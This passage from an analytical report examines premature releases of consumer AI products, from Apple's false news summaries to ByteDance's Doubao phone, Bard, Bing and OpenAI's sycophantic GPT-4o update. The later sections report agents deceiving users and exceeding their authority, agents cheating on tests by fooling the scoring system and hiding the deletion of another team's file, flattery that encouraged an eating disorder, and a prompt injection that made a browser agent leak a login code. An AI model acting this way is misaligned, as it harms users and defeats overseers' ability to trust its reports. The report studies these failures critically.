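Apple was less careful with notification summaries, which condense a stack of alerts into a line or two on the lock screen. In December 2024 the feature summarized a BBC story about Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, by falsely saying that he had shot himself. It also turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested" (Willison, 2024). Other alerts under the BBC's logo said that Luke Littler had won the world darts final before he had played it, and falsely that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025).

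Willison understood that the summaries came from a small model running on the phone itself, with about three billion parameters. Running a small model on the phone takes little computing power and keeps private messages off Apple's servers, but a small model makes more mistakes than a large one. News headlines are also difficult to shorten because they are already compressed and their meaning often depends on one word, such as "warrant". Even a low error rate produces many errors across millions of phones. If ten million people each received ten news summaries a day and one in a thousand was false, a hundred thousand false alerts would go out daily.

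The BBC complained in December. In January, Apple promised to make it clearer when AI had written a summary, which drew more criticism because the errors would continue. Apple then switched off summaries for all news and entertainment apps about a month after the Mangione alert, starting with test versions of its next software update, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Summaries for other kinds of app stayed on.

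Apple's plan for bringing back the news summaries mostly changed how they were presented. Silicon Republic reported that they would carry a warning that the feature was in beta and could make mistakes, and would appear in italics to distinguish them from ordinary alerts. Users would also be able to turn them off for a single app from the lock screen. These changes help readers who notice them, but they don't make the summaries more accurate. They help Nadal and the BBC even less, since neither agreed to try a beta feature.

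This was a premature deployment by the definition used for cars. The summaries did not reliably do what a reader would expect, and Apple added a clear label, a basic safeguard, only after complaints, then withdrew part of the feature. No public document shows what its testers had found before release. But Apple could easily have checked a few thousand summaries of real headlines against the originals, which would probably have revealed the problem.

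Apple was holding back AI features for Siri because of their quality while its AI summaries were misreporting the news. One likely reason is that users would more easily notice Siri's mistakes and blame Apple for them. If Siri finds the wrong flight, the user knows at once that Siri is bad. But someone who reads a false summary may never open the story, and if they do discover the error, they may blame the BBC. Siri's failures would have damaged Apple's own reputation, while much of the damage from the summaries fell on publishers and the people in the news, so Apple bore a smaller share of the harm (s in the worked example).

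### A phone that operates other companies' apps

ByteDance, TikTok's owner, makes a popular Chinese chatbot called Doubao. On December 1, 2025, ZTE began selling the Nubia M153, a phone with a Doubao assistant built into its operating system, for 3,499 yuan. The companies called it a technology preview and sold it only to developers and industry professionals (Li and Lv, 2025, *ZTE Launches First Phone Powered by ByteDance's Doubao AI Assistant*). The first 30,000 sold out in a day, and one reseller asked 36,000 yuan, so people outside those groups could probably get one if they paid enough.

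An assistant usually needs an app's developer to provide a connection for it, but Doubao operated apps through the screen, as a person does. It took a picture of the screen, identified the text and buttons, decided what to press and sent the phone a simulated tap, then repeated the process with the new screen. If a user asked for the cheapest pair of a certain shoe, it could search three shopping apps, collect the coupons and put the best offer in the basket, leaving the user to confirm the payment. According to *豆包手机与超级App围墙的第二次交锋* (青澄财经, 2026), Android lets only software with the phone maker's digital signature send taps to other apps. ByteDance could not have obtained that permission without a partner like ZTE.

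The apps responded almost at once. By December 3, WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, was logging users out with a warning about an abnormal login environment. Agricultural Bank of China's app also restricted the phone, according to *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025). *当梁汝波带着豆包手机来“敲门”* (银杏科技, 2026) reports that eight of 23 major apps soon had restrictions. Taobao, Meituan, Alipay, Pinduoduo and the ticket seller Maoyan blocked users from logging in. WeChat, the map app Amap and the ticket seller Damai allowed logins but blocked the assistant.

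ByteDance withdrew the assistant's control of WeChat and, within a week of the launch, announced wider limits. The assistant would no longer operate banking and payment apps, collect rewards meant for active human users, or work in competitive games, according to Webull's *Why TikTok Owner's AI Phone Is Making China's Apps Nervous*. These limits removed much of the phone's appeal.

### Security or commercial rivalry?

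The apps had good security reasons to block the phone. Sacks (2026) explains in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* that a bank could not tell the assistant's taps from the customer's, which made fraud harder to detect. She also describes a widely shared video in which a user found their bank balance visible on other devices logged into the same Doubao account. If the video was genuine, information from the screen had left the phone. Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, said in January 2026 that sending recordings of users' screens to the cloud was extremely unsafe and irresponsible.

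They also had money at stake, because a user whose assistant does the shopping doesn't see advertisements or browse recommendations. Tencent had defended its position before. It reported Huawei's AI features to regulators in 2017 and blocked links to office software from Alibaba and ByteDance in 2020, according to Caixin Global. In 2026 WeChat gave the assistants of Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo a way to send it requests directly, but did not offer this to Nubia or Doubao, according to 伯虎财经 (2026), in *二代豆包手机，还没解决旧问题*.

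WeChat's security concerns may have been sincere despite its deal with the other phone makers. When an assistant sends a request directly, WeChat decides what to reveal and what to allow, whereas an assistant that reads the screen sees everything the user sees. That difference explains why WeChat blocked screen reading, but not why ByteDance was left out of the safer method. Commercial rivalry seems the most likely reason for that.

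Other assistants besides Doubao also had too much access. Sacks describes a study in which a research institute in southern China examined six phones with AI agents. The agents used Android's accessibility permissions, which exist to help people with disabilities operate a phone. These permissions let an agent see bank card passwords and chat logs, and press buttons without notifying the user. Some phones switched the permission off after finishing a task, but others left it on after ordering a taxi. Makers could have found this simple fault before release.

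The first Doubao phone was probably released too early, although the small size of the release limited the damage. The rapid withdrawal of major functions is one of the signs of premature deployment. The companies could argue that selling 30,000 phones marked as a preview was itself a careful test. Industry contacts told Sacks that Chinese regulators were watching how the phone worked in public before deciding on rules, and that this may have been the purpose of the release. That would be a good defence if only a public release could have revealed the problems, but ByteDance could have asked WeChat and the banks for their views beforehand, and its own staff could have checked where a bank balance appeared.

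### The second phone asks permission

ByteDance was more cautious in 2026. It released a consumer version of the assistant on September 14, with phone control still marked as beta. Two days later ZTE began selling the Nubia NaviX Ultra, according to TechNode's *Nubia NaviX Ultra, the second-generation Doubao Phone, launches from RMB 5,999* (2026). A ZTE executive said security and compliance work had delayed the phone.

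The assistant now follows rules that ByteDance published with the consumer version. If an app accepts direct requests, the assistant sends one instead of operating the screen. Otherwise it may operate the screen within the developer's limits. A developer can refuse everything or only certain actions, such as taking screenshots or changing content, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026). If the developer refuses everything, the assistant only opens the app, and the user does the rest. Sensitive steps such as payments require a fingerprint.

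For the first 30 days, the assistant operated only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and those whose developers had agreed. In a launch-day test by 每日经济新闻, it could not post, order food or shop in WeChat, Xiaohongshu, Meituan or Taobao. Hsiao (2026), in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission*, writes that models can now operate a phone, but apps mostly do not allow it yet.

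On October 14 the default changed to let the assistant operate any app whose developer has not refused, with access phased in by risk level. 李 (2026), in *151款第三方应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*, counted 151 refusals that morning. By night there were 155, including 66 apps connected to Tencent and 23 to Alibaba, according to 东方财富网's *150余款应用拒绝接入！豆包手机助手还能怎么玩？* (2026). The chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi also refused, and since they compete directly with Doubao, security was probably not their only concern. The new default favours large companies, which have lawyers to read such notices, over small developers, who in effect agree if they miss the notice.

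Even where apps allow it, the assistant makes mistakes. Its makers claim that it completes more than 80% of tasks in situations they chose. Longer tasks are harder for any agent. 深眸财经 cites a completion rate of 18% for tasks of 500 steps or more, a figure that a Chinese government research institute presented at a conference in 2026. An agent can score this low even if it rarely fails at any single step. If each step succeeds 99.66% of the time and one error ruins the task, the agent completes 93% of 20-step tasks but only 18% of 500-step tasks. A successful demonstration of a short task is therefore weak evidence that the agent can complete a long one.

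More than 360,000 people reserved the second phone, and ZTE's Nubia brand reported sales of over 100 million yuan in the first second, which is only about 17,000 phones at the starting price. 伯虎财经 reports that the companies planned to make about 200,000, a tiny number for China's market. Many early buyers may have just been curious, so sales in the following months would be better evidence of demand.

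The second phone is more of an advertising problem than a safety problem. Nubia sells it as the first "AI agent smartphone", able to carry out tasks across apps, but it can't do so in many of the apps that Chinese people use most. Buyers can check the list of refusals, which ByteDance updates every Wednesday, but those who don't may pay 5,999 yuan for a feature they can seldom use.

### Who could stop each feature?

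These features differ in how much harm they could do, whether anyone could undo it, and who could stop them. The Xiaomi SU7's highway navigation is included for comparison.

| Feature | Advertised or released too early? | Main harm | Can anyone undo the harm? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Siri, 2024–2026 | Advertised | Money spent on a phone | Yes, with a refund | Apple |
| News summaries | Released | False reports about real people | Partly, with a correction | Apple; each user on their own phone |
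| First Doubao phone | Released | Exposed financial data, possible fraud | Money sometimes, privacy rarely | ByteDance, ZTE and the apps it operated |
| Xiaomi SU7 highway navigation | Released | Death or injury | No | Xiaomi and the regulator; each driver in their own car |

Apple, ByteDance and Xiaomi could all switch off a faulty feature by changing its software. How soon a company does so depends partly on who can force it to. WeChat acted against the Doubao phone within two days of its release because it could detect the assistant and log the user out. The BBC couldn't remove its logo from a false summary and could only complain to Apple, which took about a month to suspend the feature. Xiaomi's recall came almost six months after the Tongling crash, although its system posed by far the greatest danger. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and correcting a driving system takes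 longer than switching off a news summary. But the people at risk from the SU7 had the least power to stop it, since other road users can't block a car's software.

Apps' ability to block a feature also changes the incentive to release it. If the most important apps block an assistant, it attracts fewer buyers, so G falls. ByteDance learned this without waiting for a court or a regulator, and it asked for permission the second time. But WeChat can also block a competitor's safe assistant, and users who want that assistant have no say.

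## Did competition push consumer chatbots out before they were ready?

Competition probably pushed Google to release Bard before it was ready. Google had the technology for a chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had kept it from the public. It launched Bard within four months of ChatGPT, despite a warning from its own reviewers. The role of competition is less clear for later products, whose makers had other reasons to release early.

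### Bard and Bing, February 2023

Google and Microsoft announced rival chatbots a day apart. On February 6, 2023, Google's chief executive wrote in *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023) that Bard would go to trusted testers first and to the public within weeks. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, showed a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. Bing trailed far behind Google at the time, according to *Microsoft CEO says it’s important for AI to have ‘human preferences’* (O'Brien, 2023).

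Bard's first public mistake was in an advertisement, which credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had taken that picture in 2004. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value that Wednesday, according to Inquirer Business' *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023), which also attributes the loss to a dull launch event. Only testers had Bard at that point, so Google had advertised the feature too early.

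Microsoft opened the Bing chatbot to a limited group of users in 169 countries, and within about a week it was giving some of them angry or confused answers. It told a Washington Post journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry", according to Prakash (2023). In *The new Bing & Edge*, its review of the first week, Microsoft said that 71% of ratings on the AI answers were positive, and that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the chatbot or provoke it into a tone the designers had not intended.

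Microsoft then limited users to five questions per chat and 50 per day (Engadget, *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*). Five days later it raised the limits to six and 60 (Search Engine Land, *Bing limits chat sessions*). The limits ended most conversations before they could go wrong, but they didn't improve the model.

Microsoft argued that it could not develop such a product "solely in the lab". That is true of some faults, but testers could have found this one by holding long chats. If one long chat in 50 turned hostile, a hundred employees holding one each would have had an 87% chance of seeing at least one hostile chat. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the technology into Bing without more training. The cap on chat length was therefore a basic safeguard that came late, although Microsoft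 had kept the first release small and acted within days.

### What Google's reviewers said

The evidence about Bard shows what people inside Google knew, which the evidence in the Xiaomi case does not. It comes mainly from a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers, which Insurance Journal republished as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

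Google asked employees to try Bard before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third wrote that its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. In February, an employee posted a plea not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed the post. In March, reviewers submitted a risk evaluation saying that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, overruled the evaluation, according to people familiar with the matter. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards and called it an "experiment".

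Gennai disputed part of this, saying she had added risks to the reviewers' list and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with more guardrails and disclaimers. Her account changes who made the decision, but leaders still went ahead after reviewers had advised against it. Some employees thought the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors, which included Bing. They may have been right about its relative safety.

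Google had also lowered its standard for fairness, its term for reducing bias. It scored products on their readiness for release, and Gennai told staff in December 2022 that a fairness score of 80% or 85% might be enough, though child safety still had to reach 100%. The change came just before a launch, which suggests that the release date determined the standard.

### A fight over search

The saturated market here was web search. Almost everyone online already had a search engine, usually Google, and Mollman (2023) called Bing "a distant second". Microsoft could gain searches mainly by taking them from Google. Its finance staff told investors at the launch that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion a year in revenue. This figure roughly indicates the sales gain from early release (G in the worked example), before costs.

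Executives were open about the rivalry. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said he wanted people to know "that we made them dance" (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft's technology chief was worried even before ChatGPT's release. In a 2019 email that became public through an antitrust case, he said competitors' progress in AI had him "very, very worried" (Confino, 2024).

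Sam Schillace, another Microsoft executive, wrote to colleagues in March that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to "worry about things that can be fixed later", and that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run. The New York Times obtained the email, and *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* reproduces part of its article. The email can't explain the February launch because it was sent afterward, but it shows how at least one executive saw the trade-off between speed and caution.

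Google's behaviour before and after ChatGPT is better evidence than its executives' statements. Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model that Google had presented in 2021. For more than a year, Google had the model, its ethics principles and its dominance in search, but released no public chatbot. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared and with little else changed, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and accepted more risk.

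ChatGPT threatened Google's sales, but its popularity also showed that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made things up. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought people might forgive faults in anything called an experiment. In the terms of the worked example, G rose while R, the expected loss of future business, fell. The two changes happened together, so nobody can say how much each contributed to Google's haste.

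Microsoft gained less from the launch than it had hoped. *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that eight months later Nadella was testifying in court about Google's lasting power over search. The Decoder (2023) reports that he later described his challenge to Google as "exuberance". But a firm bases its release decisions on the gain it expects, and in February 2023 that gain looked enormous.

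Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google also cut staff working on responsible AI, according to Fortune (2023). Those staff might have objected to early releases, but the cuts came during much larger layoffs across the industry, so they are weak evidence that the companies decided to test less.

Google had similar trouble on a larger scale in May 2024, when it put AI Overviews, which are written answers, above its ordinary results for users in the United States. Unlike Bard's users, who had chosen to try a chatbot, these people had only searched the web. Some answers recommended glue to keep cheese on pizza and a small rock a day for minerals. Google blamed rare questions and joke pages that the system had treated as fact, and made more than a dozen changes. It said that fewer than one in seven million queries produced an answer that broke its content policies, but that figure leaves out wrong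 answers that broke no policy.

### OpenAI's flattering update

The best-documented failure of a chatbot update came in April 2025, when the market leader, OpenAI, changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

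OpenAI published two accounts within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is much more informative and reports that some testers had noticed something wrong.

The sycophancy came from reinforcement learning, a training stage in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

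An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.4 from users, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total score, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If it counts for only half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.60. The flattering answer starts to win when the main signal's weight drops below about 71%, and several small changes can add up to that drop.

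OpenAI then had several chances to catch the problem.

| Check before release | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| Safety tests | Aimed mostly at malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide |
| A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off; some worried about tone and style |
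| A specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. A larger sample would only have made the misleading result more precise. The only warning was the testers' vague unease. OpenAI weighed it against the favorable results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

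OpenAI released the update over Thursday, April 24 and Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. This was far quicker than Xiaomi's recall or Apple's suspension of its news summaries. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so if only one in ten thousand was in a fragile state and used the update, that was 50,000 people.

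OpenAI changed its release rules afterwards. It said it would:

- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even on the basis of testers' impressions and even when A/B tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch
- announce small updates too, along with their known limitations.

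The first of these would have mattered most in April, because it lets a tester's doubts count for more than users' approval. But it depends on managers accepting a vague objection when the measurements support release.

By the definition used for cars and phones, the update was premature. Testers had doubts, OpenAI added a basic test only later, and it withdrew the update within days. It is harder to say whether competition caused the release. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a rival, but The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the trial had been more likely to return to the new version each day, and that this helped it prevail despite the testers' doubts. Chatbot makers compete for daily use, though a company could value it without having a particular competitor in mind.

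The Times also described a later memo in which the head of ChatGPT told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and set a target for increasing daily users. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, but so many customers complained that it restored the old one for subscribers within days. Some customers therefore wanted the quality that OpenAI had identified as a fault, which makes them similar to the customers of the New York garages.

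The episode drew attention to the wider problem of chatbots encouraging users' delusions, which is the subject of Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). Families have since sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to GPT-4o.

### Less time for testing

GPT-4o's release was also hurried. OpenAI launched it on May 13, 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that the safety team had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff.

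The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, released in 2023, but that some had only days for newer models. People who knew the process blamed competition. A tester of GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI said that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

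Shorter testing isn't always worse, because a computer can run in an afternoon a set of questions that once took people weeks. But automated tests check for faults that somebody has already thought of, and the GPT-4o update passed most of those tests. Longer testing gives people more chance to notice something unexpected, as the GPT-4 tester did in the second month. Both newspapers relied largely on unnamed sources, but their accounts agree, and OpenAI did not deny that testing had become faster.

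External testers can still find serious problems before a release. In simulated exercises, Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out more unauthorised attacks than earlier OpenAI models, although the institute had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

### Promises that depend on rivals

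Some AI developers' safety policies address the problem in the two-firm example. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for models that could cause severe harm. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

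Anthropic had added a similar provision in 2024, in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without them, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In February 2026 it went further and dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards. Its chief scientist told Time magazine that it made little sense for one company to make such a promise while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

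The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for some dangers. If a rival's model already explains how to make a weapon, a second model that does so adds less harm, because a criminal needs only one. But the reasoning fails for the problems that ordinary users have encountered. A flattering chatbot harms its users just as much when a competitor's chatbot also flatters. The clauses cover only severe risks, so they would not have excused the GPT-4o update.

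Such a clause could slow a race or speed it up. A firm that promises to wait only while its rival waits gives the rival a reason to hold back, which an unconditional promise doesn't. But if one firm wrongly believes that another has dropped its safeguards, both may end up without them. OpenAI's commitment to confirm and announce the change reduces that danger, since the accused rival could at least reply.

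### Assistants that act

By 2025 chatbots were starting to act for their users as well as answer them. That July OpenAI released a ChatGPT agent that could browse websites, fill in forms and shop, and in October it released a browser, Atlas. The search company Perplexity had its own browser, Comet. Anthropic began testing a version of Claude that worked inside Google's Chrome, and Google gave paying American users a similar feature in January 2026.

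All of these products had a known weakness called prompt injection, in which an agent may follow instructions planted in a web page or email as if they came from its user. In August 2025, researchers at the browser maker Brave showed that hidden text in a Reddit comment could make Comet hand over a user's email address and a one-time login code. Chatbots have the same weakness, but an agent logged into someone's email can do much more harm by following a planted instruction.

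The companies acknowledged the risks when they released these products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, advised against using its agent for anything high-stakes or giving it much personal information. When OpenAI launched Atlas, its head of security called prompt injection an unsolved problem. Anthropic reported that in its own tests, attacks on Claude in Chrome succeeded 23.6% of the time without defences and 11.2% with them, and it first released the product to only 1,000 subscribers. It widened access after reporting an attack success rate of about 1% for a newer model, though on a different test.

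Warnings like these are evidence against calling the products premature, but only to the extent that buyers read them and lower their expectations. Someone who watches an advertisement for an assistant that books holidays may never see a security chief's post. Anthropic's approach is more convincing because it didn't depend on buyers reading a warning. Most people could not use the feature until its error rate had fallen.

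OpenClaw, an agent that spread quickly in early 2026, shows that an unsafe agent can reach the public without competition between firms if enough people want one. A single programmer released it as free, open-source software. The project had no shareholders and no market share to defend. People gave it control of their computers, email and messages despite warnings from security researchers.

Evidence on how agents behave in use is plentiful but hard to interpret. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in 25 of them the agents both exceeded their authority and used deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports, of which 17% describe destructive actions and 3.4% severe harm. An AI model sorted these reports, and nobody has verified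 them. They come mostly from programmers' websites, so they are better evidence about coding tools than about agents that book holidays. Neither collection counts the tasks that went well, so a failure rate can't be calculated from either.

### Cheap, alike and different underneath

Falling prices suggest that chatbots are turning into a commodity. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on an advanced science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), measured the trend on five benchmarks and found that costs fell fastest in mathematics.

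The decline is steepest when a level of performance is new, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge extra for being first, but only briefly, because competition and better technology remove the premium. Epoch AI, the research group that published their work, also points to open models that run on a home computer and are a year or less behind the best. It concludes that to keep an advantage, a firm has to build better models or offer something extra, such as links to other services.

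Falling prices alone don't prove that the products are interchangeable. Computers got much cheaper over decades, yet the newest ones still sold at a premium. Investors may also be funding part of the decline by covering AI companies' losses. And the figures track the cost of a fixed level of performance, not what consumers pay. ChatGPT's standard subscription cost $20 a month when it began in February 2023 and still did three years later, but by then it could also search the web, make images and operate a browser. This is feature competition, but the market was still gaining users quickly.

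Products that look alike can still differ in ways buyers don't see. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat by fooling the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent asked to free storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report it.

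The table gives results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and, for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
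| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Buyers can't infer much from a brand name, since cheating rates among Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, so these are not rates for everyday use. Still, a customer comparing two assistants by price and answer quality would not know that one was far more likely to fake its work, because a successful cheat looks like a finished task.

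In Shapiro's model, a careful maker needs a larger price premium when buyers take longer to discover a product's quality after purchase. Buyers could take a long time to discover cheating like this. With prices falling as fast as Roodman and Bye found, that premium may not last. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete as hard as anyone, had the seven lowest cheating rates, possibly because businesses pay for agents to work unsupervised and notice when the work is false. Public test results could give consumers some of this knowledge, though few will look up a cheating rate before downloading a free app.

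Resistance to attack varies just as widely. In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking the least resistant model after about six attempts and the most resistant after about 230. An attacker with a computer can easily make 230 attempts, so even the most resistant of these models needs other protection.

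### Investors, data and the case for gradual release

Pressure also came from investors. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) reports that Pichai promised investors on an earnings call that new AI would reach the public "very soon", days before Google announced Bard. But Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after a rushed advertisement and a weak event, so investors did not simply reward speed. Part of their worry was that Google was losing to Microsoft, so the pressure from investors came partly from the same rivalry for users.

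Competition can also delay a feature. In December 2025, after Google released a strong new model, Altman declared a "code red" of his own. According to press reports, he told staff to improve ChatGPT's basic quality and postpone other projects, including advertising and agents for shopping and health. Unlike Google's code red, which had sped up product releases, OpenAI's delayed some, probably because users could compare ChatGPT's answers with Gemini's and see which were better.

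Companies also release chatbots early to collect data. Users reveal faults and preferences that developers would not think of, and some Google staff wanted new technology in public hands early for that reason. Microsoft learned from Bing's first week that people used it for entertainment, which the company had not fully foreseen. But user data can also mislead. OpenAI benefited from the thumbs-up ratings it could collect after releasing ChatGPT, but those ratings also helped cause the chatbot's sycophancy.

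AI companies also give a safety argument for early release. OpenAI has long argued that releasing gradually stronger models lets society adapt and exposes problems while they are still small. The belief may be sincere, and some evidence supports it. Bing's hostile replies reached a limited group, and Microsoft capped the length of chats before opening the chatbot to everyone. Anthropic likewise started with 1,000 Chrome users to find problems before a wider release.

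OpenAI tried its April 2025 update on a small number of users, heard doubts from its experts, and then released it to everyone in two days. A company that released products gradually for safety would have widened access slowly and stopped when testers had doubts.

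## Do advertising rules slow deployment?

An advertising rule limits what a company may claim about a product but leaves the company free to sell it. It can delay a release only indirectly, by reducing what the company gains from releasing early. Companies changed their wording after an official meeting in China, and Apple and Tesla changed theirs in American cases, but there is little sign that any of them delayed a feature as a result.

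### How a rule about words could change a release date

In the worked example, a firm waits only if a rule cuts its gain from early release (G = 60) below the 20 it pays for the harm. Even a perfectly enforced advertising rule removes only the part of the gain that comes from exaggeration. If 40 of the 60 comes from what the feature really does, the firm still releases on the same day, with a more modest advertisement, whereas it waits if only 10 does.

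A rule about wording also doesn't reduce carmakers' fear that buyers will avoid a brand without driver assistance. It could still improve safety without affecting release dates, if accurate names remind drivers to watch the road.

### The meeting of April 16, 2025

Eighteen days after the Tongling crash, China's industry ministry met representatives of nearly 60 carmakers. *China bans ‘smart, autonomous’ driving terms from car ads*, a Reuters article published by Free Malaysia Today, reports that carmakers could no longer advertise driver assistance as "smart driving" or "autonomous driving". Reuters saw a transcript of the meeting, which one attendee confirmed. Williams (2025), in *China Cracks Down On Driver Assistance Marketing After Fatal Xiaomi Crash*, adds that carmakers could not call a feature "beta" and had to state its level of assistance. The ministry also required approval for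 over-the-air updates to driver assistance, which could delay a feature directly.

The ministry's public statement was much vaguer. In it, the ministry told carmakers to test driver assistance fully, make its limits clear, inform users and avoid exaggerated or false advertising, according to SMM's *MIIT* (2025). The statement did not list any forbidden words, so the evidence for the best-known part of the ban comes from the transcript.

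Officials at the meeting were explaining an existing notice, not creating a new law. The ministry and the market regulator had issued the notice, which covered vehicle approval, recalls and software updates, on February 25, more than a month before the crash (CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission* describes it). China's advertising law already banned false advertising, with fines of three to five times the cost of the advertisement. But carmakers had a strong reason to obey even an informal instruction, because the ministry decides which models may go on sale.

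In August 2025 the two agencies published a draft notice that would bar carmakers from suggesting, in a system's name or marketing, that drivers could treat driver assistance as automated driving. This is a better rule than a list of banned words because it covers any misleading name, but it is also harder to enforce because officials have to judge whether a name is misleading.

### New names for the same features

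Xiaomi replaced "smart driving" with "assisted driving" on its ordering pages by early May 2025. Tesla had dropped "FSD", short for Full Self-Driving, from the name of its Chinese software in March, a few days before the crash. Williams reports that China had already banned the full name, so the April meeting does not explain that change. BYD kept the name God's Eye, which contains neither forbidden term but still suggests that the system sees everything.

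Carmakers kept announcing features after the meeting. Huawei presented a new version of its driver-assistance system, ADS 4, six days later. In October 2026, officials were still telling carmakers to avoid exaggerated advertising, which suggests that the first instruction had not stopped the practice.

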